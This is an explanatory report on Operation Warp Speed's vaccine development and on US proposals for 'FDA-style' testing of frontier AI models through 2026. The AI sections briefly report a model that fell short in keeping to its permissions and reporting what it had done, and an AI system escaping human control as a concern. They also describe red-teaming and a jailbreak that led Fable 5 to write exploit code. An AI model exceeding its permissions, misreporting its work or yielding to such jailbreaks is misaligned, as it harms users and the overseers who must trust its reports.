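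Officials chose six vaccines from more than a hundred candidates and backed all six at once. Two were messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. Two were viral-vector vaccines, which deliver instructions inside a different, disabled virus, and two were protein vaccines, which contain the piece itself. The contract values below come from ANCOR's *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022), a briefing posted by an association of disability service providers. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes each vaccine's progress.

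| Company | Technology | Federal contract | Progress by the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | In use |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | In use |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | In phase III |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | In phase III |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.67 billion | In phase III |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | Not yet in phase III |

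D'Souza and her co-authors use estimates for 20 candidates to show why it made sense to spread the money across technologies. The four candidates most likely to succeed each had a 28.8 percent chance. If their chances were independent, at least one would work with probability 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74 percent. But three of the four used the same technology and might all fail for the same reason, which lowered the estimated probability to 63 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66 percent, although that vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance on its own. Backing all 20 would have raised it to 87 percent, so the programme could have failed however much the government spent.

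The government paid companies in two ways. Push funding covers a company's costs in advance, and pull funding pays only for a finished product. Suppose two companies each need to spend $1 billion to develop a vaccine, and one has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 10 percent. The second company can expect to break even only if a successful vaccine would bring in at least $10 billion. If the government promises $10 billion for each vaccine that works, it can expect to pay (0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion, or $6 billion. Covering both companies' costs in advance would take only $2 billion. But a company with none of its own money at stake may exaggerate its costs or pursue a pet project. Operation Warp Speed therefore combined push and pull funding, using advance orders for doses as the pull. Pfizer accepted only an advance order, which depended on the FDA authorizing or approving its vaccine.

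Companies also began large-scale manufacturing before they had trial results. Normally a company waits for approval, because the factory and the doses are worthless if the product fails. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production, and in most cases the government bore the risk.

### The Pfizer vaccine, step by step

The vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech was the first that the FDA authorized.

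| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 10, 2020 | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| April | The first volunteers join early trials |
| July 27 | The main trial, a combined phase II and III, begins |
| October 6 | The FDA publishes its conditions for emergency authorization |
| November 14 | Pfizer closes the data for its application |
| November 20 | Pfizer applies to the FDA |
| December 10 | Outside advisers vote 17–4 in favour, with one abstention |
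| December 11 | The FDA authorizes the vaccine |
| December 14 | Vaccination begins |

Pfizer planned to enrol 30,000 people in the main trial and later expanded it to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a position paper by German and Austrian allergy societies. Researchers gave two doses of the vaccine to a randomly chosen half of the participants and salt water to the other half, then waited for people to catch Covid-19. The trial's length depended on the number of cases. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) describes a plan to look at the results after 62, 92 and 120 cases and to do the final analysis after 164.

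By mid-November, 8 of the 18,198 vaccinated people in the main analysis had fallen ill, compared with 162 of the 18,325 who received the placebo. The vaccine's efficacy is the proportion of cases it prevented:

1 − (8 ÷ 18,198) ÷ (162 ÷ 18,325) ≈ 95%

The FDA had asked for at least 50 percent, with enough data to be fairly sure that the true figure was above 30.

In December, the FDA issued the vaccine an emergency use authorization, which is temporary permission to use an unapproved product in a declared emergency, rather than full approval. The law requires only a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective", known and potential benefits that outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative. For Covid-19 vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take, the FDA asked for much more, including a phase III trial with clear and compelling results.

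The most contentious condition was that companies follow participants for a median of two months after the last dose. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), by two FDA vaccine officials, explains that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks. Two months would also give some sign of whether protection faded quickly. Full approval generally requires at least six months of safety data. The condition made authorization before the November 3 presidential election unlikely (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020), and the White House had reportedly tried to block it (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). When the FDA published it anyway, President Trump called it "just another political hit job", according to Roll Call.

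### Where the time savings came from

| Step | Usual time | Time in 2020 | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing phase II data before phase III | Up to 6 months | 3 weeks (one company) | Overlapping work |
| Running phase III | 1 to 4 years | 110 days (Pfizer) | Many infections and a very large trial |
| Following participants after the last dose | At least 6 months | Median of 2 months | Emergency rules |
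| FDA review | 6 to 10 months for a new drug | 21 days (Pfizer) | Priority and extra staff |
| Signing a federal contract | 6 months | 3 weeks | Flexible contracting |

Some of these steps ran at the same time, so the savings don't add up to a total.

The table also leaves out research done before the pandemic, which may have saved the most time. American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* traces part of the time saved to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which began work on mRNA vaccines in 2010 and gave Moderna $25 million in 2013. In 2019, Moderna reported good results from a small human trial of an mRNA vaccine against another virus, chikungunya. In 2020, it designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days and had doses ready for human testing in 63 days. Data from earlier products also let companies skip some animal studies. One company told GAO that it already had more than ten toxicology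 studies of vaccines made with the same technology.

Companies saved more time by overlapping their trials. Every company that had reached phase III by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase I, although all six first collected safety and immune-response data from a small number of people. It's less clear how much of this saving to credit to the FDA. *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, says that FDA review between phases II and III fell from as much as six months to about three weeks. GAO gives the same figures, but it got them from one company's officials, who were describing how long the company took to examine its own data. GAO's account is probably more reliable because it comes from the people who did the work. If so, much of the usual gap between phases is not regulatory delay.

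High infection rates, though bad for the public, shortened the vaccine trials. The number of cases in a trial is roughly the number of participants multiplied by the infection rate and the length of the trial. Pfizer's trial had enough cases to produce a result even though fewer than 1 percent of its placebo group fell ill in time to be counted. If infections had been a quarter as common, the same trial would have needed about four times as long. Most drug developers don't have this advantage, especially those working on early-stage cancers.

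Money can make up for some of this by paying for a larger trial. At the same infection rate, a trial with 44,000 people collects the cases it needs in about two-thirds of the time a trial with 30,000 takes. Pfizer paid for its own trial, but it had been promised a $1.95 billion order, and BioNTech received $445 million from the German government. Moderna had less cash and little experience of large trials, so it depended more on federal money and on help from the National Institutes of Health.

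The FDA made substantial changes of its own. D'Souza and her co-authors report that the agency moved staff onto the vaccines, assessed trial data as they arrived and gave companies quick feedback. In one case it issued guidance in two weeks, which typically takes a year.

None of this replaced the large randomized trial. Pfizer's was more than ten times the size of a typical phase III drug trial. Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, said his team had worked out "the parts we can accelerate and those we shouldn't" (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*).

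### How many lives did the vaccines save?

The Institute for Progress says that Operation Warp Speed saved 140,000 American lives by May 2021. This matches an estimate by Gupta and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, who compared deaths in states that vaccinated quickly with deaths in slower states. D'Souza and colleagues cite a higher estimate of 235,000 deaths averted in the first ten months, from Steele and colleagues (2022). Steele's team used data on infections, vaccination rates and vaccine effectiveness to estimate how many vaccinated adults would otherwise have died. They left out unvaccinated people who benefited because others were less likely to infect them.

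Models that simulate the spread of the virus give much larger numbers. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated in 2022 that vaccines had prevented 3.2 million American deaths in two years. Watson and colleagues (2022) put the worldwide total at 14.4 million in the first year, or 19.8 million including deaths that governments had missed. These results depend on how people would have behaved without a vaccine. If they had stayed at home more as deaths rose, the virus would have killed fewer of them.

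A more recent estimate is far lower. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) calculated that vaccines had averted about 2.5 million deaths worldwide by 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They multiplied the number of people vaccinated before infection by the risk of death at each age, rather than simulating the epidemic. They assumed that vaccines prevented 75 percent of deaths before the Omicron variant and 50 percent afterwards. Even 1.4 million deaths averted is a very large benefit, but the gap between this estimate and Watson's shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

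These figures describe what vaccines achieved, and Operation Warp Speed was responsible for only part of that. Pfizer would probably have produced a vaccine without the programme, though perhaps later and in smaller quantities. American Affairs credits the programme with saving millions of lives, which is plausible only if the higher estimates are right and most of the doses are attributed to the programme. A better approach is to estimate how much sooner vaccines arrived because of it. D'Souza and her co-authors cite a calculation that building factories early reduced the harm to the United States by $390 billion, if it made the programme's production capacity available three months sooner.

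The value of emergency authorization is easier to see. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval on August 23, 2021, more than eight months after authorizing it. Steele's estimate of 235,000 lives saved runs to the end of September. If Americans had not been able to get any vaccine until late August, nearly all of those people would have died. That overstates the benefit somewhat, because without the emergency route Pfizer and the FDA would have tried to finish the full process sooner. But it is still strong evidence that a regulator can save many lives in an emergency by accepting a shorter safety record.

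### Could vaccines have arrived sooner?

Some critics think the government should have gone further and allowed human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed this in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* in March 2020, and the campaign group 1Day Sooner signed up tens of thousands of people willing to take part.

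A challenge trial needs far fewer people because nobody has to wait for infections. British researchers later exposed young, healthy, unvaccinated volunteers to the virus, and 18 of the 34 in the analysis became infected. At that rate, a trial with 50 vaccinated people and 50 on a placebo would produce about 26 infections in the placebo group. If the vaccine prevented 95 percent of infections, the vaccinated group would have only one or two, and researchers could have a clear answer within weeks.

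But such a small trial reveals little about side effects. The FDA wanted well over 3,000 participants followed for at least a month after their last dose, and a median follow-up of two months. Pfizer's trial had enough cases and enough follow-up at about the same time, in mid-November. A challenge trial that proved efficacy in September would therefore have saved little time unless Pfizer had also started its large safety study earlier or the FDA had relaxed its follow-up rule. A trial of volunteers in their twenties also can't show how well a vaccine protects people in their eighties. In 2020, doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Preparation takes time too, and the British team didn't infect its first volunteer until March 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Supporters can reasonably reply that governments could have started preparing a year earlier.

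Earlier authorization is a simpler proposal. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA did. Between November 30 and February 5, total Covid-19 deaths in the United States rose from about 260,000 to 449,000, or roughly 2,800 a day. Critics sometimes multiply a figure like this by the days of delay, which overstates the deaths caused by the delay because authorization would not have ended the pandemic immediately. For the FDA's 21-day review, this method gives about 59,000 deaths.

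A better estimate starts with the number of doses Americans had received by January 15, about 12.3 million. At 2,800 deaths a day in a population of 330 million, the average risk of death over three weeks was about 180 per million. Giving each of those doses to the same person 21 days earlier would therefore have prevented about 2,000 deaths. Many early recipients lived in nursing homes and were at much higher risk. If the average recipient's risk was ten times the national average, the figure would be about 20,000. Both estimates assume that each dose was fully effective immediately, which makes them too high, but they also leave out people vaccinated later, who would have benefited too if the whole campaign had started three weeks earlier. Matching Britain's date would have prevented a bit less than half as many deaths.

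The FDA was not the only bottleneck, because manufacturing and distribution were also slow. Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which was about ten times too high, according to BioCentury. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. By mid-January, states had given people only about 40 percent of the doses delivered to them. An earlier start might have helped solve these problems sooner.

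Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the follow-up short could destroy the credibility of any authorization, and a vaccine doesn't protect people who refuse it. It's hard to say how many people the two-month rule persuaded. The extra data on Pfizer's vaccine revealed no serious safety problem, but they also missed the rare severe allergic reactions that appeared after authorization, at a rate of about 11 per million doses. The 18,801 vaccinated people in the safety data had received nearly 38,000 doses, so researchers could expect only 0.4 cases at that rate, and the trial had excluded people with a history of such reactions. Following the same people for a few more months would not have changed either fact.

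Early authorization also limits what researchers can learn. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, a scientific review, points out that people in the placebo group could then get the vaccine, which made a long-term comparison between the groups impossible. The FDA had asked companies to continue their trials, but it is hard to withhold an effective vaccine from volunteers during a pandemic.

### A fast regulator, industrial policy or a special case?

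In *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson use Operation Warp Speed as proof that American government can be both ambitious and quick. They describe officials who looked for whatever was delaying vaccines and removed it by spending money or changing a rule. This fits their wider argument that slow government is a choice. The FDA's behaviour in 2020 supports them, since the agency did in weeks what usually takes it months, under much the same laws.

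The economist Alex Tabarrok, a market-minded critic of the FDA, also supported the programme but draws a narrower lesson. His 2022 Marginal Revolution post *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* credits the programme with committing to buy doses, lifting FDA rules, paying for large trials and building factories early. He thinks people underrate the role of luck. The scientific ideas already existed, the staff at Pfizer and Moderna were extraordinarily motivated, and vaccines were worth perhaps a hundred times more to society than to the companies that sold them. He expects the approach to work elsewhere only when most of these conditions hold, and suggests protecting the electrical grid from solar storms as one possibility.

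American Affairs, by contrast, calls the programme a "triumph and validation of industrial policy". It argues that the United States invents technologies but often fails to manufacture them at scale, because private investors avoid the cost of new factories. DARPA had shown that mRNA vaccines were promising, but large drug companies had declined to invest. The government then guaranteed demand, paid for production lines and sent the Army Corps of Engineers to oversee construction. This explains better than deregulation does how companies made so many doses. It is less convincing on why the first vaccine was authorized in December, since Pfizer had refused federal money to develop it.

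D'Souza and her co-authors see the programme as a special case. They argue a crash programme makes sense only for a problem of national importance that is urgent, needs unusual coordination, has a clearly defined technical goal and offers companies too little profit. Alzheimer's disease fails this test because a cure would be very profitable without special help, and scientists don't yet know enough about the disease to specify what the government should order. The Institute for Progress agrees that the full model would fail a cost-benefit test for most problems, though it would reuse some features, such as purchase commitments and streamlined regulation. Its agreement is not independent, because two of the paper's four authors work there.

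These readings conflict less than they seem to, because each emphasises a different part of the programme. For drug approval, the most useful evidence is the 21-day review, which shows that the FDA can assess a very large trial quickly when it has enough staff and treats the product as urgent. The agency would need more reviewers to do this routinely, because staff who move to one product have less time for others. Even then, a three-week review would save only about five to nine months on an ordinary drug, whose human trials take two to six and a half years. The programme provides no evidence that the FDA should accept weaker proof of efficacy, since the vaccine easily passed a demanding trial. Accepting a shorter safety record was a concession, and one success does not show how often doing so would go wrong. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also received emergency authorization, and regulators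 later restricted its use because of rare blood clots.

The programme is stronger evidence for paying for tests and doing work in parallel, because both saved time without lowering the standard of proof. The extra cost is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected waste. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, building it early would bring a product to patients 90 days sooner, and the product has a 20 percent chance of working. The expected waste is 80 percent of $1 billion, or $800 million. The expected benefit is 20 percent of 90 days, or 18 days' worth of the harm the product would prevent. Building early is therefore worthwhile if the product would prevent more than about $44 million of harm a day.

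Covid-19 was costing the United States around $26 billion a day, so the decision was easy. But some ordinary drugs would pass too. At the official value of $11.3 million per life that D'Souza and her co-authors use, a drug that prevented 2,000 deaths a year would be worth about $62 million a day. The drug's maker would earn only a fraction of that value but bear the whole loss if the drug failed. Unless someone else shares the cost, a company will therefore usually wait for the results of one step before it pays for the next.

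## How did an "FDA for AI" become a live proposal, and what testing is required now?

Lawyers and computer scientists had been proposing an FDA for AI for almost a decade before a senior White House official took up the idea in May 2026. Less than a month later, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any such plan, but ten days after that the government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. American developers still don't need anyone's permission to release a model.

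### From a law journal to the Senate

The comparison goes back at least to *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt. Tutt expected lawsuits and prosecutions to work badly on their own, so he proposed that developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms should need a federal agency's approval before selling them. Developers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had done enough to prevent harmful misuse. This standard is close to the one for drugs. It suits a product with a defined job, such as a self-driving car, but is harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no single intended use.

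The idea reached Congress in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deployed a model widely. The third witness, from IBM, preferred rules for particular uses of AI. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system run by an independent body, but Congress did not enact it.

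President Biden issued an executive order on reporting test results the next month, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then the industry was also less keen on licensing. Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful models.

### Mythos Preview and the "FDA drug" remark

Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed, in every major operating system and web browser. The partners used the model to strengthen their defences through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon gave a similar model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a selected group. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent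 and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. No law had required Anthropic to hold the model back, so a less cautious company could legally have released it.

On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" on AI security. He said future models that might create security holes should go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* quotes the remark at length. Hassett did not say how much proof a developer would need or who would judge it.

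The obvious candidate was CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. That same week it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had completed 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But it had only about 30 staff and had received $30 million since its creation in 2024, less than similar centres in Canada and Singapore. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, called it "chronically underfunded" and wanted Congress to give it $50–100 million a year.

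Hassett's idea did not last long. CSIS reports that technology companies and others in the White House objected to it, and also to a milder plan that would have required companies to share models with the government before general release. By May 21, when Trump was due to sign an order in front of industry executives, the text made sharing voluntary. Trump cancelled the event anyway and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026).

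The cancelled draft may have been only slightly stricter than the final order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the draft as stricter, but CSIS compared a leaked copy with the final text and found one notable change. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final order gave it 30. An unnamed source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

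### What the June order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, much of which concerns the government's own computer security. The section on testing, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a two-stage process.

First, security agencies would develop classified tests for advanced hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the defence of government networks, would decide which models qualify. Second, a developer could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners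 together. The 30 days would end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

The FDA also has 30 days to review a new drug before its first human trial, but the company must apply, and the FDA can block the trial. Under the June order, a developer can decline to take part, or take part and then release the model whatever the results. The tests cover only hacking, so they would not detect a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or a tendency to evade human control.

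Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for a clause against licensing, according to Axios. Under the final text, nothing in the testing section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore can't be used to require a licence, but Congress could still create one. The government also keeps its powers under other laws, and those powers soon proved important.

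CSIS doubted that the order would change much, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Some safety advocates were more pleased, mainly by the change in tone. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS, a news site, that a year earlier the White House had rejected AI safety as a concern.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a few Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

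On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. It used its power to control exports, which can cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so the order also applied to foreigners in America, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, and Fortune (2026) noted that the decision could put investors off.

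The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic learned that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which it later traced to a report by Amazon researchers. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and argued that applying such a strict standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

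Anthropic then tested eight other models on the same tasks, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including its own small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the suspension improved security very little, because an attacker could have used one of the others. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government may have known more than it put in the letter.

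The dispute ended in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | The public regains access to Fable 5 |

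In the meantime, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help them.

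Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This is the closest the United States has come to approving an AI model, but the process was quite different from drug approval. The government acted three days after release, using a power Congress had created to control exports. Unlike a drug company dealing with the FDA, Anthropic did not know beforehand even roughly what evidence the government would want or how long a review should take. The episode looks more like a product recall, except that the regulator did not publish its reasons.

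Some of the critics' complaints about the FDA apply here, since users lost a product for nearly three weeks over a danger that may have been negligible. But the suspension is weak evidence against a regular testing system, because Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The company argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law.

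### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The June order's 60-day deadline fell on Saturday, August 1. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed the following Monday that the voluntary testing framework was final and that companies would come in to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents. The administration did not publish the framework.

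The secrecy is partly justified, since a public list of hacking tests might help attackers, or help developers train their models to pass. But it also makes the process hard to trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out in October that there was no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also recommended that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The FDA sets and applies its own standards too, but it issues public guidance on them.

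Companies and the White House made several announcements over two days in late September. On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but fell short in keeping to its permissions and reporting what it had done. As with Mythos Preview, the company made this decision itself.

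The next day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. The definition could matter later if Congress or an agency uses it to decide which models a rule covers.

Trump also signed an accord that day with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk of xAI. Under its main terms, each company would set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check that they function, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories left open whether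 to turn these steps into law "over time".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company can break it without legal penalty. Some of the signatories were already doing parts of it or had promised to. The auditor's task is also narrower than a drug reviewer's. An auditor could find that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures are too weak to make its models safe. Still, outside auditors would see things the public does not, and a company that has signed in front of the president may find it awkward to refuse them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought voluntary steps were the wrong approach and called for legal liability and regulation.

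### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, revived the drug comparison on October 6 on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said that persuading the FDA to approve a drug takes a great deal of work and costs something like a billion dollars. He wanted at least that much from AI companies, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026).

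Hinton had recently attended a closed briefing for US senators, where the idea came up. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview from 虎嗅网, explains that he wanted to move the burden of proof. Developers usually release a model and fix problems as they appear. Under his proposal, they would have to gather evidence of safety before release and submit it to independent assessment. He thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, given its value in science, medicine and education. He said there might be only a year or two before the situation became much worse, because developers were increasingly using AI to improve AI, but he called this speculation.

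Hassett and Hinton used the same comparison for different problems. Hassett was concerned with models that expose businesses and government to hackers, and spoke of a "roadmap" for companies. Hinton also worries about AI systems escaping human control, for which tests are much less developed. Neither specified the equivalent of a phase III trial. A company valued at nearly a trillion dollars could afford Hinton's figure of a billion dollars, but a start-up or a university probably could not.

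The White House did not adopt the proposal. Two days before the podcast, Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In November, he told foreign leaders that AI's dangers needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

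### What the law requires in December 2026

No federal law covers the testing of frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Developers therefore have to run the tests they have promised, but they largely choose those tests themselves, and California does not have to approve the results.

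New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, was closer to approval regulation, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even then, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued afterwards. The final law leaves out that prohibition and largely follows California's.

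Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require an independent audit. Because the audits are annual rather than tied to releases, a developer could launch several models between audits.

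The European Union's AI Act is stricter about testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run evaluations, including adversarial tests, to reduce any "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. They give most of their documentation to regulators rather than the public. The European Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

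| Rule | Status | Testing | Publication | Independent audit | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | As the developer's own framework provides | Yes | Yearly, from 2028 | No |
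| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Mostly to regulators | No, but regulators can run their own evaluation | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | By the government, for hacking ability | No | No | No |
| September accord | Voluntary | Internal controls only | No | Yes, of the controls | No |
| FDA rules for new drugs | In force | Yes, including human trials | Partly | FDA reviewers and site inspectors | Yes |

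The penalties differ too. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the largest ones. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A drug company breaks federal law the first time it sells a new medicine without approval, and the government can seize the product.

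## Why do critics say AI testing would repeat the harms of drug approval?

When Kevin Hassett compared AI approval to drug approval in May 2026, several critics of the FDA objected within days. They argued that anyone who thinks caution about drugs costs lives should expect the same from caution about AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. People blame a gatekeeper when a product it allowed does harm, but rarely when it holds back a product that would have helped.
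2. Gatekeepers therefore delay too much, as the FDA has done with drugs.
3. AI models bring large benefits, some of them medical.
4. A government body with a veto over AI models would face the same pressures as the FDA.
5. People use one AI model for many purposes, so a delay would hold back the whole economy and not just one treatment.

If all five premises are true, an FDA for AI would also cause unseen deaths through delay, perhaps more than drug approval does. The studies of drug delay support a modest version of premise 2. The last three premises depend on facts about AI.

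### The critics and their texts

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay from May 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. It is probably by Neil Chilson, Adam Thierer or both, since it uses the words "we wrote" about a 2023 article that the AI Now Institute credits to both men. Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, according to Reason. The essay opens with the late approval of beta blockers, then lists benefits that an AI gatekeeper could delay, such as help with reading scans, spotting rare diseases and discovering drugs. It concludes that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because the delay could slow progress in every field at once.

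Ross Marchand, who directs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, made a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He feared that officials would block life-saving AI services on a hunch that they might give bad advice. As evidence of the FDA's caution, he noted that it approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than in 2024, even though the number of drugs in testing had risen from about 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. This evidence is weak because many of the extra drugs would still be in trials, and a count of approvals doesn't show whether the rejected drugs worked.

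The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". In reply, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone wanted to slow AI in medicine, and raised the question of lives AI might end. The first question doesn't really answer Andreessen, since a general approval rule could slow medical AI even if nobody intended it to. The second is a better reply, because a count of lives lost to delay leaves out the deaths that delay might prevent.

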